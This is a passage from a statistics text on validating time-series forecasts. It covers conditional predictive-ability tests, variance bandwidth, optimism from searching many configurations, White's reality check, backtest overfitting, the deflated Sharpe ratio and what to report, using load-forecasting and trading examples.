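Giacomini and White's decision rule rests on a conditional test of whether anything known at forecast time predicts the difference in loss between two methods. If the trees are better only in cold spells, a regression of the linear model's loss minus the tree-based model's loss might predict $-2$ MW on ordinary days and 3 MW in the cold. The test needs a long record when forecasts reach far ahead. In McCracken's simulations of a model fitted once, at a horizon of 12 steps, a 5 percent test with equally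 good methods rejected 44 percent of the time with 25 test rows, 12 percent with 175 and 8 percent with 1,000. In a later paper on Giacomini and White's conditional test, he stresses that two methods are very unlikely to be equally accurate under all conditions. The size of the predicted difference is therefore more useful than the rejection.

Drift in the ranking can make the ordinary test miss real differences, although the test then almost never rejects wrongly. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the average difference in error changes over time, the estimated long-run variance becomes far too large. In the first section's example, the linear model's error minus the tree-based model's was −7, −6, −4, +3 and +9 MW on the five blocks. An insignificant result there would hide that the tree-based model became more accurate in the last two blocks, which is what the operator most needs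 to notice.

Diebold's more basic objection is that an analyst can find out which of two models better describes a process without giving up data to a split, by fitting both to the full record and comparing them with an $F$-test or a penalised likelihood. He accepts out-of-sample tests for learning how forecasts have compared historically. Giacomini and White partly agree, since they see little reason to test population parameters out of sample when the data are stationary. The operator, however, must choose between forecasts from estimated models while conditions change.

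The choice of bandwidth can change a study's conclusion. Lis and colleagues predicted averages of volatility estimates that each cover 252 trading days, so neighbouring labels share almost a year of data. They tested whether news text improved a standard volatility model in 33 combinations of stock and horizon, and corrected for all 792 tests. With a bandwidth equal to the forecast horizon, adding text made the forecasts significantly better in two combinations and significantly worse in 30. With a bandwidth of about a year, it made them significantly better in none and significantly worse in three.

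The simplest forecast, which repeats the last available value, had the lowest average loss at every horizon. At 22 days its loss was 33 percent below the standard model's. But that gain came entirely from three stocks, and the standard model was better on six of the eleven stocks. Readers can tell that the standard model was a weak benchmark on those three only because the simple forecast was included.

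### The best of many configurations

The optimism from reporting the best of several scores has an upper limit. Let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be the errors in $N$ scores, each normal with mean zero and standard error $\varsigma$. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max X_i}\big] \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_i}\big] = N e^{\lambda^2\varsigma^2/2}.$$

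Taking logarithms and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\varsigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \leq \varsigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The bound holds whether or not the scores are independent. For $\varsigma = 0.02$, close to the operator's standard error, it compares with the exact expectation for independent scores as follows:

| Configurations tried | Upper bound | Independent scores |
|---|---|---|
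| 5 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.054 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 0.065 |

If all 40 configurations in the operator's grid had a true loss of 0.130 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.087, which is too optimistic by 0.043. In practice the errors are far from independent, because every configuration is scored on the same days. If any two scores have a correlation of $r$, the optimism is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At $r = 0.9$ it falls to 0.014, which is still larger than most real differences between the configurations.

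Short tests make this worse, because halving the number of test days raises $\varsigma$ by 41 percent. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* adds that a search also favours the configuration that benefits most from a leak, so a leak with a small average effect can have a large effect on the winner.

### Corrections for the search

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test of whether the best configuration really beats a benchmark, given everything else the analyst tried. It works by resampling:

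1. For each configuration, compute the average improvement over the benchmark across the test days, and note the largest.
2. Build an artificial record by joining randomly chosen stretches of consecutive days, with the same days for every configuration. Recompute each average, subtract its original value, and note the largest result.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The $p$-value is the share of repetitions whose largest result is at least as big as the one from step 1.

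In White's reality check, subtracting each configuration's average advantage over the benchmark simulates a case in which no configuration beats it. Resampling the same days for all configurations preserves their correlation, so 40 near-copies count for much less than 40 independent tries. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews versions of the test for models whose estimation error does not vanish, which matters for models that are refitted repeatedly.

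The list of configurations has to include those that performed poorly. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White revisited a study of 26 trading rules, enlarged the set to represent the universe from which such rules come, and applied it to 100 years of daily Dow Jones prices.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures how often the winner on one half of the data does badly on the other half. The analyst cuts the test period into an even number of blocks, chooses the best configuration on every possible half of them, and ranks it on the remaining half. Suppose that four configurations have these mean absolute errors, in MW, on four blocks:

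| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 23 | 34 | 36 |
| B | 26 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| C | 30 | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| D | 28 | 31 | 29 | 32 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four:

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | B | 2nd |
| 1 and 4 | B | 2nd |
| 2 and 3 | C | 2nd |
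| 2 and 4 | C | 2nd |
| 3 and 4 | C | 3rd |

The winner ranks in the lower half in two of the six cases, so the estimated probability is 0.33. A course chapter, *Backtesting and Validation*, gives 0.05 as the threshold for rejecting a strategy. Four blocks are too few for a reliable estimate, and sixteen would give 12,870 cases.

Both failures in the example occur when the configuration is chosen on only the earliest or only the latest blocks. Configuration A gets worse over time and C gets better, so the failures come from drift and have little to do with the number of configurations. The method treats the blocks as interchangeable and often chooses on later data and tests on earlier data, so the analyst can't separate these two causes from the single number and has to look at which halves failed.

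For trading strategies, Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the Sharpe ratio for the search and for returns that are not normal. For roughly normal returns and small ratios, the corrected figure is

$$\Phi\big((SR - SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $SR$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period over $n$ periods, and $SR_0$ is the highest ratio to expect from $N$ strategies without skill. A value near 1 indicates that the search alone is unlikely to explain the result.

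### One history, many researchers

These corrections depend on the number of configurations tried, and one team's count may be far too low. If 25 teams each test 40 configurations on the same public load record, the best published result is the best of 1,000. With independent scores and $\varsigma = 0.02$, its expected optimism is 0.065, but each team would correct for only 0.043. White regards reusing data in this way as practically unavoidable with time series, because usually only one history exists.

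*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* cites a study in which the returns of 97 published stock-return predictors were 26 percent lower outside the original samples and 58 percent lower after publication. Part of the decline after publication comes from investors trading on the published results. The paper also cites a recommendation to require a $t$-statistic above 3.0, instead of 2.0, for a newly discovered factor.

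### Conditions that no test block contains

A standard error describes the conditions that occurred during the test. The proof of Li's bound on the error from untested days, $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$, shows why the bound applies to every statistic. Two possible histories can be identical on every tested day and in all the training data, while the loss on the untested days is higher by $\Delta$ in the second. The average loss over the whole record then differs by $(1-\beta)\Delta$, but the analyst has the same test results in both cases and so reports the same number. That number must miss at least one of the two averages by at least half the difference. More precise results on the tested days do not lower the bound.

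The same reasoning applies to conditions that have not occurred at all. Suppose the 750 test days contain no severe cold, and the model's loss in severe cold would be 0.50 instead of 0.13. Twenty such days in the coming year would raise the year's average by 0.020, about as much as the standard error. More mild winters would shrink the standard error without reducing this risk. The operator can at least list the range of temperatures in the test blocks. The operator can also leave the coldest month out of training and score the model on it, as a partial check of how well it predicts in weather colder than any it trained on.

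### What 34 quarterly windows can show

*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* is a useful example because it reports a weak result in full. The study traded 100 U.S. stocks with rules based on daily prices and volumes. Each fold trained on 252 trading days and tested on the next 63, and the next fold started 63 days later. This gave 34 test windows up to 2024.

The average return was 0.14 percent a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.82 percent. The $t$-statistic was 0.96, the $p$-value 0.34, and the 95 percent interval ran from −0.12 to 0.43 percent. The results are therefore compatible with a small loss, no skill, or a return three times the reported average. The paper estimates that 34 windows give about a 12 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size, and that about 540 would raise it to 80 percent. The usual formula for testing a single average gives about $(1.96+0.84)^2/0.17^2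 \approx 270$ windows, which is still 68 years of quarterly data.

The paper's tests don't adjust for multiple comparisons. The quarterly Sharpe ratio was $0.14/0.82 = 0.17$, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of $\Phi(0.98) = 0.84$ if only one strategy was tried. If the strategy was the best of ten independent ones, $SR_0$, the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of ten strategies without skill, would be about 0.27, and the deflated Sharpe ratio would drop to 0.28.

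The paper also finds that the rules lost 0.16 percent a quarter in the calm markets of 2015 to 2019 and gained 0.60 percent a quarter in the volatile markets of 2020 to 2024, a difference with a $p$-value of 0.12. These averages are inconsistent with the overall average of 0.14 percent, because 16 calm windows and 18 volatile ones at those rates would average 0.24 percent. Each regime is also a single five-year stretch, so the 34 windows provide only one comparison between two periods, and anything else that changed around 2020 would explain the pattern equally well.

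Comparing the strategy with a simple baseline is more informative than any of the tests. The strategy's exposure to the market was 0.058, and the market index gained 3.31 percent a quarter. Holding the index at that exposure would have earned about 0.19 percent a quarter, more than the strategy did. The sample also included only stocks that traded throughout the decade, which favours the strategy.

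### What to report

Readers can judge a walk-forward result only if they know how the analyst produced it. For selection bias, AQR's *Machine Learning* argues that the key is to disclose the results the researcher discarded. The operator's report might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Split dates | Five test blocks of 150 days, starting on days 751, 901, 1,051, 1,201 and 1,351, with a refit every 30 days |
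| Gap | 14 rows before each refit, for a ten-day label horizon and five days of other delays |
| Training window | Expanding from day 1, with equal weights |
| Tuning schedule | A new search before each test block, on the three preceding 150-day blocks |
| Configurations tried | 40 in each search, plus two feature sets and a neural network dropped earlier |
| Loss in each block | 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.19, with an average of 0.148 and a standard error of 0.02 (bandwidth of 30 days) |
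| Simple baseline on the same days | 0.24 for repeating the latest known ten-day average |

Reporting each block's loss with its training size helps readers interpret the early losses, which are pessimistic because those models had less training data. If the operator also publishes the daily losses of all 40 configurations, readers can choose their own bandwidth, compare any two models, and run White's test.
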